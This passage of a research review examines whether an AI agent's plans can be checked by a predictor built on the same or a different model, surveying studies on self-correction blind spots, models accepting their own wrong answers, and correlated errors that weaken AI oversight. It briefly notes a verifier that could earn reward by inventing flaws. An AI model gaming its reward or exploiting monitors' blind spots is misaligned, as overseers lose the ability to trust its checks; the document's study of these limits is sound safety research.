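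A more accurate prediction can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose that action A is worth 80 and action B is worth 100, and that a model values A correctly. If it values B at 200, it is off by 100 but chooses the right action. If it values B at 70, it is off by only 30 but chooses the wrong one. An agent like WebDreamer only needs to rank its options correctly. A gate has a harder job, since it often judges a single plan and its verdict may depend on a single fact. A forecast that is right about every table except the invoices is very accurate by most measures, but it leads the gate to approve the deletion.

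### Forecasting the output of faulty programs

The closest test of whether a model can check its own plans comes from programming. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024; Alex Gu of MIT, not Yu Gu of WebDreamer) collected "counterfeits", which are incorrect programs written by language models that look plausible enough to pass a weak check. In one example, a function should report whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The counterfeit compares each string with itself, so it returns true for every non-empty list and passes any test where the correct answer is true.

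Gu and colleagues built twelve sets of 360 to 1,190 programs, each set half correct and half counterfeit. The programs came from the open model families CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. They gave models three tasks using these sets.

The first was to decide whether a program meets its specification. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they leaned towards calling programs correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and didn't share that bias.

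In the second task the model received a program and an input and had to predict the output, which is a small version of forecasting what a plan will do. All the models did well on correct programs, and on counterfeits when the program happened to handle the input properly. Their accuracy dropped sharply on inputs that exposed the fault, which are the cases where a check is needed. On these inputs the models often predicted the output that a correct program would have produced, and the three weaker models sometimes predicted it more often than the real output. Gu and colleagues had removed the problem statement, so the models could only have inferred the program's purpose from the code. Hiding the planner's goal from a predictor to get a more neutral forecast may therefore not help much. The delete command's purpose is just as clear, and a predictor could similarly forecast that it will delete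 only the inactive customers.

In the third task, the model was told that its program was wrong, but not which test had failed, and had to repair it. In most settings, repair succeeded less often than writing a new program from scratch.

Gu and colleagues found no evidence that a model has more trouble with its own counterfeits than with those of other models. That fits with the counterfeits being hard for models in general, rather than hard because the judge shares weights with the model that wrote them. But the result is an average, so it can't show whether two models miss the same programs. It also doesn't cover GPT-4 judging its own work, because none of the counterfeits came from GPT-4.

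Some failures were errors in checking, made even though the model understood the task. In one case, GPT-3.5 approved a program that only counted opening and closing brackets, although the specification required each closing bracket to come after its opening one. GPT-3.5 understood this requirement when asked to write the function itself. More generally, models judged counterfeits no more accurately on problems they could easily solve than on problems they found hard, so a planner's skill at a task is a poor guide to its skill at checking the task.

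GPT-4 was the strongest model in the experiment and made far fewer of these mistakes. Current systems are much better at programming than GPT-4 was, so the 60% and 80% figures are not estimates of today's accuracy. But every model has its own counterfeits, the wrong programs it still rates as plausible enough to write, and a stronger model's may be subtler. Among the models that Gu and colleagues tested, counterfeits from stronger and weaker models were equally hard to judge.

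Evidence about programs applies fairly directly to plans that are code, such as database commands. The programming test is easier in one way, because the predictor can see everything that determines the output. The effect of a delete command also depends on table definitions, permissions and data that the predictor may never see. The test is harder in another way, because it includes only faults that had already passed a weak check, while a planner's mistakes also include obvious ones.

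### Robots that predict their own failures

Some robot controllers generate an action and its forecast together, which makes it possible to look at both after a failure. They start from video generators, networks that have learned from enormous amounts of video how scenes develop. DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA, receives camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It then generates the next moments of video together with the motor commands that belong to them. With $o$ for the future video, $a$ for the actions and $h$ for everything the network has received, the joint prediction splits into two parts:

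$$\pi(o, a \mid h) = \pi(o \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid o, h).$$

The first part predicts what the camera will see, and the second finds the actions that would produce it. One network learns both. After each short burst of movement, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so errors in the predicted video don't build up.

Builders have good reason to use one network both to choose actions and to predict their effects. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, trained a network to choose actions and to predict the video that follows from given actions. It succeeded 36.7% of the time on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 28.3% for a similar network whose video predictions ignored the actions. Learning to choose actions also improved the video predictions.

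DreamZero's actions follow its video closely, so if the video shows a mistaken plan, the robot carries it out. Ye and colleagues attribute most of its failures to the video rather than the actions. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), in *GreenWAM*, found that this depends on the robot's surroundings. They trained their controller on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, such as stacking blocks, with 50 demonstrations of each. It succeeded in 87% of trials in scenes like the demonstrations and in 48% after they changed the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height. They then compared the predicted video with what had happened in 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting.

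In familiar scenes, the network correctly predicted 19 of the 20 failures, including how they ended. The video showed the gripper never releasing its block, or blocks stacked in the wrong order, and the robot then did the same. In altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from the network's perception of the scene. Sometimes the predicted video differed from what happened. In other cases, the video correctly showed the robot picking up a distractor, an irrelevant object on the table.

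A check that examined the predicted video before the robot moved could have stopped most of the failures in familiar scenes. The forecast was accurate in those cases and only needed to be compared with the task, as in WebDreamer's scoring step. When the video was wrong, it showed the plan succeeding, so the same check would have approved it. In the distractor cases, the video was accurate, and a checker that could tell the target from the distractor would have rejected the plan. A checker built on the same network would probably confuse the two objects as well and approve it. Sidorov and colleagues don't say how many of the 13 were distractor cases.

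They didn't build such a check either, and it would be limited because each prediction covers only about a second. It might show that a block is about to land in the wrong place, but not that the robot has chosen the wrong order for the whole stack. The samples are also small. If the 20 familiar-scene failures are representative, the true share of correctly predicted failures could be from about 75% to nearly 100%, and the 13 in 20 result is compatible with a true share from about 41% to 85%.

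In the altered scenes, the gap between the predicted frames and what the camera then recorded was another warning sign. Success fell from 85% in the episodes with the smallest gaps to 27% in those with the largest, and a third of all episodes were in that worst group. The gap was useful even over the first 100 steps, as episodes that began with accurate predictions succeeded twice as often as those that began with poor ones. It was less useful in familiar scenes, where success stayed between 86% and 96% for all but the 6% of episodes with the largest gaps. Comparing forecasts with events could therefore catch some failures that reading the forecast would miss, provided that the first few actions do no lasting harm. A robot arm can usually stop after a second of bad movement, but a single delete command may have removed the invoices before anyone can make the comparison.

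## When can a model find its own mistakes?

A planner that reviews its own plan has only its weights and the text in its context. A second pass adds computation, so the planner can recompute a row count, finish an inference, or detect that a later step undoes an earlier one. It still can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the text.

A little notation makes the argument exact. Let $X$ be a fact about the world, such as what a cascade rule does, $W$ the weights, $C$ the text the model reads and $Y$ the answer from the second pass. Apart from random choices made in generating the words, $Y$ depends only on $W$ and $C$, so

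$$I(X; Y \mid W, C) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone who already knew everything that the weights and the text imply would learn nothing more about cascade rules from a second answer. But one pass draws out only part of what they imply, and another can recover some of the rest. On this argument, self-review can find slips and broken inferences but not misconceptions.

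A model can correct its own slips almost by definition, because an error that it corrects on a second look counts as a slip. This leaves open how many of its real mistakes it can correct, which depends partly on the subject. A false theorem contradicts definitions that the model knows, so enough computation would in principle expose it. But nobody can derive from first principles whether a deletion cascades, because that depends on what engineers decided. Some false beliefs fall between these cases, because they conflict with other things the model has learned, such as examples from a manual, which it might recall during a long chain of reasoning.

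Repeated checking does not help if the model has no chance of spotting the error on any pass. If each pass has an independent probability $p > 0$ of spotting it, at least one of $n$ passes does so with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1$, that is 81% after 16 passes and 99.9% after 64. These figures assume that one detection is enough, whereas a majority vote would almost always miss an error that each pass has only a 10% chance of spotting.

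### The same error from two speakers

To tell a slip from missing knowledge, a researcher needs errors that the model can demonstrably fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) plants such errors by putting the same wrong answer, word for word, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In one of the simplest cases, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The model explains that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message, but stops without correcting the error when it is in its own reply.

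Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as a ratio:

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects the user's errors and its own equally well, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The test used three sets of errors: 286 in trivial questions, 1,313 that GPT-4.1 had inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems, and 448 that language models had made themselves in harder problems. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. On the school problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was the user's and 18% when it was in their own reply.

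Two closed models from Anthropic did better, with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. But even Sonnet 4 corrected only 42.7% of the trivial errors in its own replies. It corrected 99.7% of them in users' messages, so a gap in its arithmetic can't explain the difference.

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot of the open models shrank by 89.3% on average, and their accuracy on the school problems rose from 18% to 80%. "Wait" contains no mathematics, so the models must already have known how to fix the error. But the word does hint that something is wrong. Every planted answer in the benchmark is wrong, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

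Planted errors are also a poor sample of the mistakes a model makes itself. Tsui chose this design to make sure that the models had the knowledge to correct the errors, so it can't measure how often they lack that knowledge. A smaller test with natural errors gave a much lower figure. It used mistakes in mathematics and factual questions that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. Tsui showed each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Without the two hardest sources of mathematics problems, they still scored only 10.5% to 12.5%. Tsui reads the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, since a model can fail to fix an error for reasons other than ignorance.

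### Why the speaker matters

The most likely cause is the fine-tuning data. People who write example answers, or choose between answers, prefer polished ones, so the data rarely includes an answer that makes a mistake and then corrects it. In the ordinary fine-tuning collections that Tsui examined, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

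To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, and its blind spot fell by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it probably learned to recheck its work rather than new mathematics. The 76% slightly overstates the gain, because the blind spot also shrinks when accuracy on errors in the user's message falls, and on the school problems that accuracy fell from 65% to 56%. But accuracy on errors in the model's own reply rose much more, from 2% to 36%. The reasoning models Tsui tested had a small blind spot or none, so 64.5% probably overstates the problem for agents that run on such models today.

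In the 2026 revision of the paper, Tsui also looked for the mechanism inside the network. While a model reads an error, its internal state $h$ is a long list of numbers. Averaging the difference between the two versions of each planted error gives a direction,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{own reply}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user's message}}\right).$$

Tsui then subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the state while the model processed an error in its own reply, which moves the state towards the one it would have if the user had made the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three times $d$ raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. The direction therefore causes part of the blind spot, though 25.8% is well short of the model's 65% on users' errors. Adding "Wait" barely moves the state along $d$, so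 it must work some other way, which Tsui has not identified. The experiment covers only two small models, and it can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where the error is in the conversation, because both change together.

The general theory in Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, doesn't hold up. They claim that the blind spot appears when $\rho$, a measure of how errors grow inside the network, is at least 1, and that a correction word works if its influence exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. But that threshold is zero or negative whenever $\rho \ge 1$, so any word would fix every model that has the blind spot. They also derive the opposite inequality in their proof.

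An experiment on agents comes closer to the review of a plan. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in an agent's record of its own thinking and asked the agent to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim, unchanged, as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases in each. When the claim was repeated in one of these forms, the model named and rejected it more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations. On ordering puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the claims without the repetition and 93% with it.

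Part of that gain comes from showing the model where to look. In the plain audit, the model had to search its whole record, whereas the repeated claim was presented by itself. In a further test on one model, Chen, Su and colleagues found that isolating the claim and changing its speaker each contributed. Someone reviewing a real plan doesn't know which sentence to isolate. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That is harmless in a puzzle, but a planner that does the same may leave the faulty command in its plan.

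A predictor built on the planner's own base model should see the plan in a fresh session, presented as somebody else's work. This is easy to do, but it may not be enough to catch the planner's mistakes.

### Accepting one's own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could catch their own mistakes. Six open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged, in a fresh session, whether a proposed answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

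A model that accepts nearly everything would produce the same figure, so Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without telling them who had written it. That gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows for chance variation between questions and answers. In simplified form it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \gamma_d + \sigma_v\,\mathbf{1}[g = v] + u.$$

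Here $\alpha_v$ is the general permissiveness of the judging model $v$, $\beta_g$ is how easily any judge accepts wrong answers from the answering model $g$, $\gamma_d$ is an adjustment for the dataset, and $u$ is random variation. The term $\sigma_v$ applies only when a model judges its own answer. If it is positive, the model accepts its own wrong answers more readily than its general permissiveness and the plausibility of those answers would predict.

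$\sigma_v$ was positive for all six models, and the odds ratio $e^{\sigma_v}$ ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% of its own comparable wrong answers at the lower ratio and 90% at the higher. Using a miss rate measured on other models' mistakes in the earlier calculation would therefore greatly underestimate how often these models miss their own.

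A model may accept its own mistakes because it still holds the false beliefs that caused them, or because it favours answers phrased the way it would phrase them. Jin and colleagues tested for this preference with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, models accepted their own correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. The extra 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12) suggest an effect specific to errors, but the difference was not significant for any single model after correcting for testing six models. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a general preference for the model's own answers. When the predictor decides whether a plan goes ahead, that preference makes it more likely to approve a bad one.

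Another of their tests removes the preference altogether by having the model answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the new attempt corrected 8.3%, repeated the same or a compatible error in 75.7%, and gave another wrong or unclear answer in the remaining 16%. These repeated errors fit the description of misconceptions, although with images some are mistakes of perception, such as locating a lesion on the wrong side both times. A second pass doesn't help with either. The 8.3% is close to Tsui's result for natural errors, despite the difference in subject and method. For small models, at least, a fresh attempt seems to correct roughly one natural mistake in ten.

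Jin and colleagues then built a better check, MirageCheck, from the same weights. The model answers the question again from scratch and turns the difference between its two answers into a narrow question about the image. It answers that question in a new session without seeing either answer, then decides which answer the observation supports. Averaged over the models and datasets, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 73% to 40%. Their averages also imply that the share of correct answers accepted fell from 84% to 62%. MirageCheck is therefore somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also rejects many more answers of both kinds.

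Errors that pass the check become harder to remove later. The models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and at most 6% were corrected. A planner that revises its plan using its own forecasts follows the same process.

### Frontier models on hard proofs

Much larger models make fewer mistakes, and they might also recognise more of those they make. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hard2Verify* with 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. They kept 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong.

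The three models then judged all the steps. GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones) at 86.5%, against 83.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues' scores imply that Gemini accepted about a fifth of the wrong steps as correct and Claude accepted more than half.

Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at catching its own mistakes. GPT-5 too caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes were probably just harder to see. In Jin and colleagues' regression, $\beta_g$ captures that effect, not the self term. All three models, including Claude itself, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. The experiment has no self term, so it neither confirms nor rules out that frontier models are especially bad at catching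 their own errors. Each model did judge more of its own steps correctly than it had got right, which means that it caught more wrong steps than it rejected correct ones.

The weaker model's errors were more obvious in these solutions, but not in the counterfeit programs studied by Gu and colleagues, perhaps because those programs had all passed a weak check.

Pandit and colleagues also compared longer reasoning with majority voting as ways of using more computation. Letting OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its balanced F1 score, which penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything, from 61 to 75, and raised the smaller gpt-oss-20B's score from 60 to 71. A majority vote over as many as 16 short attempts by the smaller model gained almost nothing, whereas one long attempt can reach a conclusion that a short one never does.

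### What training adds

Developers have trained models to criticise the kind of output they produce. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that was left out of their critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on code, partly using bugs that people had inserted on purpose. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist.

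In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write mathematical proofs and to check them. They first found that when they asked a proof writer to produce and assess a proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The writer and verifier came from the same base model, so shared starting weights can't have been the whole problem.

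The verifier learned first. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$ for a score $s'$ when the experts had given $s$. It could earn this by guessing the right score and inventing the flaws, so Shao and colleagues trained a further model to check whether the flaws it listed were real. The proof writer then started from the verifier's weights. For a proof in the required format, its reward was

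$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is high only if the writer's assessment of its own proof is accurate and well justified. A writer that produces a worthless proof and correctly says why earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

The final model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as judged by human experts, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proof, though Shao and colleagues don't report how often it missed a flaw. Still, this is good evidence that training can stop a model from approving most of its own faulty work without changing its base model.

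The mathematicians' scores gave the model information from outside itself. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians. It ran many checks of each proof, used other runs to verify any flaws the checks reported, and gave the proof a low score if enough of the flaws were confirmed. If one check in ten notices a flaw, at least one of 64 checks will almost certainly notice it, and training on the resulting scores makes a single check more likely to notice it next time. A proof whose flaws no check ever notices would get a perfect score, and the model would learn to approve it.

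### From proofs to plans

None of these experiments had a model forecast the effects of a plan. Their results apply best where the plan and its supporting documents contain everything that determines the outcome. A faulty join in a database query, steps in the wrong order, and failure to use a table definition read sixty steps earlier all resemble errors in a proof. A predictor built on the same base model should catch many such errors if it reads the plan in a fresh session and has time to reason. Training like DeepSeek's could help it catch more of them, if someone can score its forecasts.

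The results for small models are the better guide when the outcome depends on a fact the model has learned wrongly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats when it is asked the same question several times. Detectors that check the model's own internal state for errors performed poorly on these, but a model from another family often didn't make the same errors. This consistency is dangerous in a gate, because a designer who samples the predictor ten times and gets the same forecast each time may mistake the agreement for confidence.

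If a model makes a mistake because it lacks a fact or has a false one, the correct fact has to come from outside the model, and it must be relevant to the question. Jin and colleagues asked five models whether a marked region lay, for example, left or right of the centre of an image. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, and in 57% when they also received the region's true horizontal position. When they received its vertical position instead, which was also true but irrelevant, they were correct in 44%. A predictor that receives the whole database manual may do no better than one that receives nothing, while the single paragraph on how cascade rules take effect could change its forecast. But someone would pick that paragraph only if they suspected that cascade rules were the problem, and the planner's own base model gives them no reason to.

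Explaining past mistakes doesn't help a model much in catching new ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six frontier models judged which of several answers a teenager had written, then learned the truth and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions. In the sessions where it judged each case independently, it also had the lowest accuracy of the six and stated the highest confidence. A planner that deletes invoices because it misread a cascade rule may explain the error convincingly and still misread the next rule in the same way.

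## Does shared pretraining give models the same misconceptions?

A planner and a predictor fine-tuned from one base model share their starting weights, but they usually also share a developer, pretraining text, training methods, and often some fine-tuning examples. To measure the effect of the weights alone, a researcher has to keep everything else the same and change only the pretraining run.

### One collection of text, five pretraining runs

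In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran such an experiment at Google with reward models. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and should give higher scores to responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models or to pick the best of several responses.

They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies learned from the same public collection of web text by the same method and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and decided which part of the collection each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained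 on. The largest ones agreed with people's choice between two summaries of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more when they had to pick the best of many responses. A separate language model wrote 64 summaries of each post, or 32 replies to each user of a chat assistant. One reward model chose the response it scored highest, and the others scored that response too. These are the average scores:

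| Task and model size | Random response | Chosen response, scored by the model that chose it | Scored by others from the same pretraining run | Scored by others from a different run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Replies, 220M | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Replies, 770M | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
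| Replies, 3B | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

At the largest size, the model that chose a summary scored it 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Models from the same run scored it 0.25 lower than the chooser did, so they detected about half of the overestimate and shared the rest. Across the six rows, they detected 27% to 59% of the overestimate. The true overestimate could be larger, because a flaw that all 25 models miss doesn't create a difference between their scores.

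Agreement in ranking followed the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to earn high scores from one reward model, and every 2,000 steps they compared how pairs of reward models ranked five of its summaries of the same post. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the summaries identically, fell during training. It was substantially lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models gave the same one the top score 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

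All of these models used the same text collection, preference data and method, so the extra agreement must come from what one pretraining run happened to leave in the weights. This is the last term in the earlier formula that separates shared difficulty from shared weights. No run got through the whole collection, so part of the extra agreement may come from passages that one run included and another didn't, but those passages also affect the models only through the weights.

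The effect grew as the choice became more extreme. For summaries at the largest size, the gap between scores from the same run and from a different run was 0.09 when the reward model chose between two summaries and 0.28 when it chose among 64. The effect is modest on ordinary cases. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, two models from the same pretraining run disagreed in 7.2% to 8.6% of cases, depending on size, and two models from different runs disagreed in 10.1% to 10.7%. Sharing a run removed only 15% to 33% of the disagreement. If harmful plans tend to be unusual, the results for extreme choices are the better guide to plan checking.

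In both experiments, larger models from the same run differed more from each other. In Zhong's, the effect of the pretraining run shrank from 3.5 percentage points at the smallest size to 1.5 at the largest. In Eisenstein's, the corresponding score gap fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for replies but showed no steady trend for summaries, and they concluded that it doesn't disappear with scale. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment with a frontier model would mean paying for its pretraining several times.

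Later work has done little to settle this question. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the more efficient ways of combining reward models proposed since then all start from a single pretrained model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) does consider models fine-tuned from one foundation model, but its measure for this case compares average error rates on different test sets. That can show that models fine-tuned from a good base model tend to be good, but not that two of them fail on the same case.

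### Agreement between models from different developers

A predictor from another company differs from the planner in more than its pretraining run, because its developer chose its training text, design and fine-tuning separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models still agree despite these differences, using two existing sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covers 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The other covers 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark.

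When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

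Kim and colleagues used regressions to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, where the architecture of many models is secret, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, even if they came from different companies.

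These figures probably understate the effect of a shared base model, because two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights. One HELM pair, Meta's Llama 3.2 model with image input and its Llama 3.1 text model, was closer to a planner and a predictor built on one base. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which Kim and colleagues consider consistent with one having been built from the other. This may be an extreme case, since adding image input to a model needn't change much about how it answers questions in text. Another pair, one model from Google and the other from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them, so a buyer who chooses a predictor by the developer's name can't be sure of getting a different model.

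For plan checking, agreement on shared errors is less important than how often the second model errs once the first has. Kim and colleagues don't report this, but a rough value follows from their regressions. Suppose that two typical HELM models from different companies have the same error rate $e$, and let $b$ be the share of questions that both get wrong. At least one of them is wrong on a share $2e - b$. The two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, and on 24% of those that at least one gets wrong. These are the same questions, so

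$$0.60\,b = 0.24\,(2e - b), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b \approx 0.57\,e.$$

When one model is wrong, the other is therefore wrong about 57% of the time. Their overall agreement rate of 69% implies that $e$ is about 29%, so the second model would be wrong only about 29% of the time if the errors were independent. A different developer's model would still catch many mistakes on these questions, but it would miss about twice as many as its own error rate suggests. In about 34% of the first model's errors, the second gives the same wrong answer. These misses are more dangerous because a predictor that expects a different wrong outcome may still stop the plan.

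### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that corrects for this. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how confident each model is. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of a question. The observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models coincide, averaged over the set of questions $D$:

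$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and $n_x$ is the number of options. The second term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two models achieve:

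$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 0 for models that agree as often as chance predicts and 1 for models that always give the same answer with certainty.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that models trained on each other's output within one company wouldn't distort the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, did not seem different enough to make errors more diverse.

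CAPA's chance level assumes that all questions are equally hard for a given model, an assumption that Eckhardt and Lee's variance term corrects. Suppose that two unrelated models both answer the easy half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and guess at random on the other half. Each is right 75% of the time, and they agree on 75% of the questions. The formula's chance level is only 62.5%, so $\kappa$ is 0.33 although the models share no misconceptions. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their trend, and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. This is evidence that errors become more alike as accuracy rises, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity at a given accuracy comes from difficulty.

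Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key, which is close to what a gate does. Every judge gave higher marks to models with a higher CAPA relative to itself, and the link remained after they controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. These are correlations, as Goel and colleagues point out, and a judge might favour a familiar style as well as a familiar mistake.

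### Agreement without a shared belief

Models can also agree on a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to its content. In the extreme case, two models that both answer "A" on questions they can't solve will agree on all the resulting errors. Kim's agreement rate and CAPA would both count this agreement as similarity.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (July 2026), Ali looked for gaps in knowledge that models share. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, each model should tend to get the questions that need it all right or all wrong, more than differences in overall skill explain. Ali gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models from ten families and calculated the correlation between results on each pair of questions. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix measure how large such groups of questions are. The largest eigenvalue reflected overall skill.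 The second was 49.9, above the range in Ali's simulations of models that differ only in skill and guess when they don't know.

Ali then repeated the test three times with the options moved to different letters. The pattern behind the second eigenvalue followed the letters rather than the questions, so most of what looked like shared knowledge was a preference for certain letters. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Without that model, the second eigenvalue dropped to 35.0, within the simulated range.

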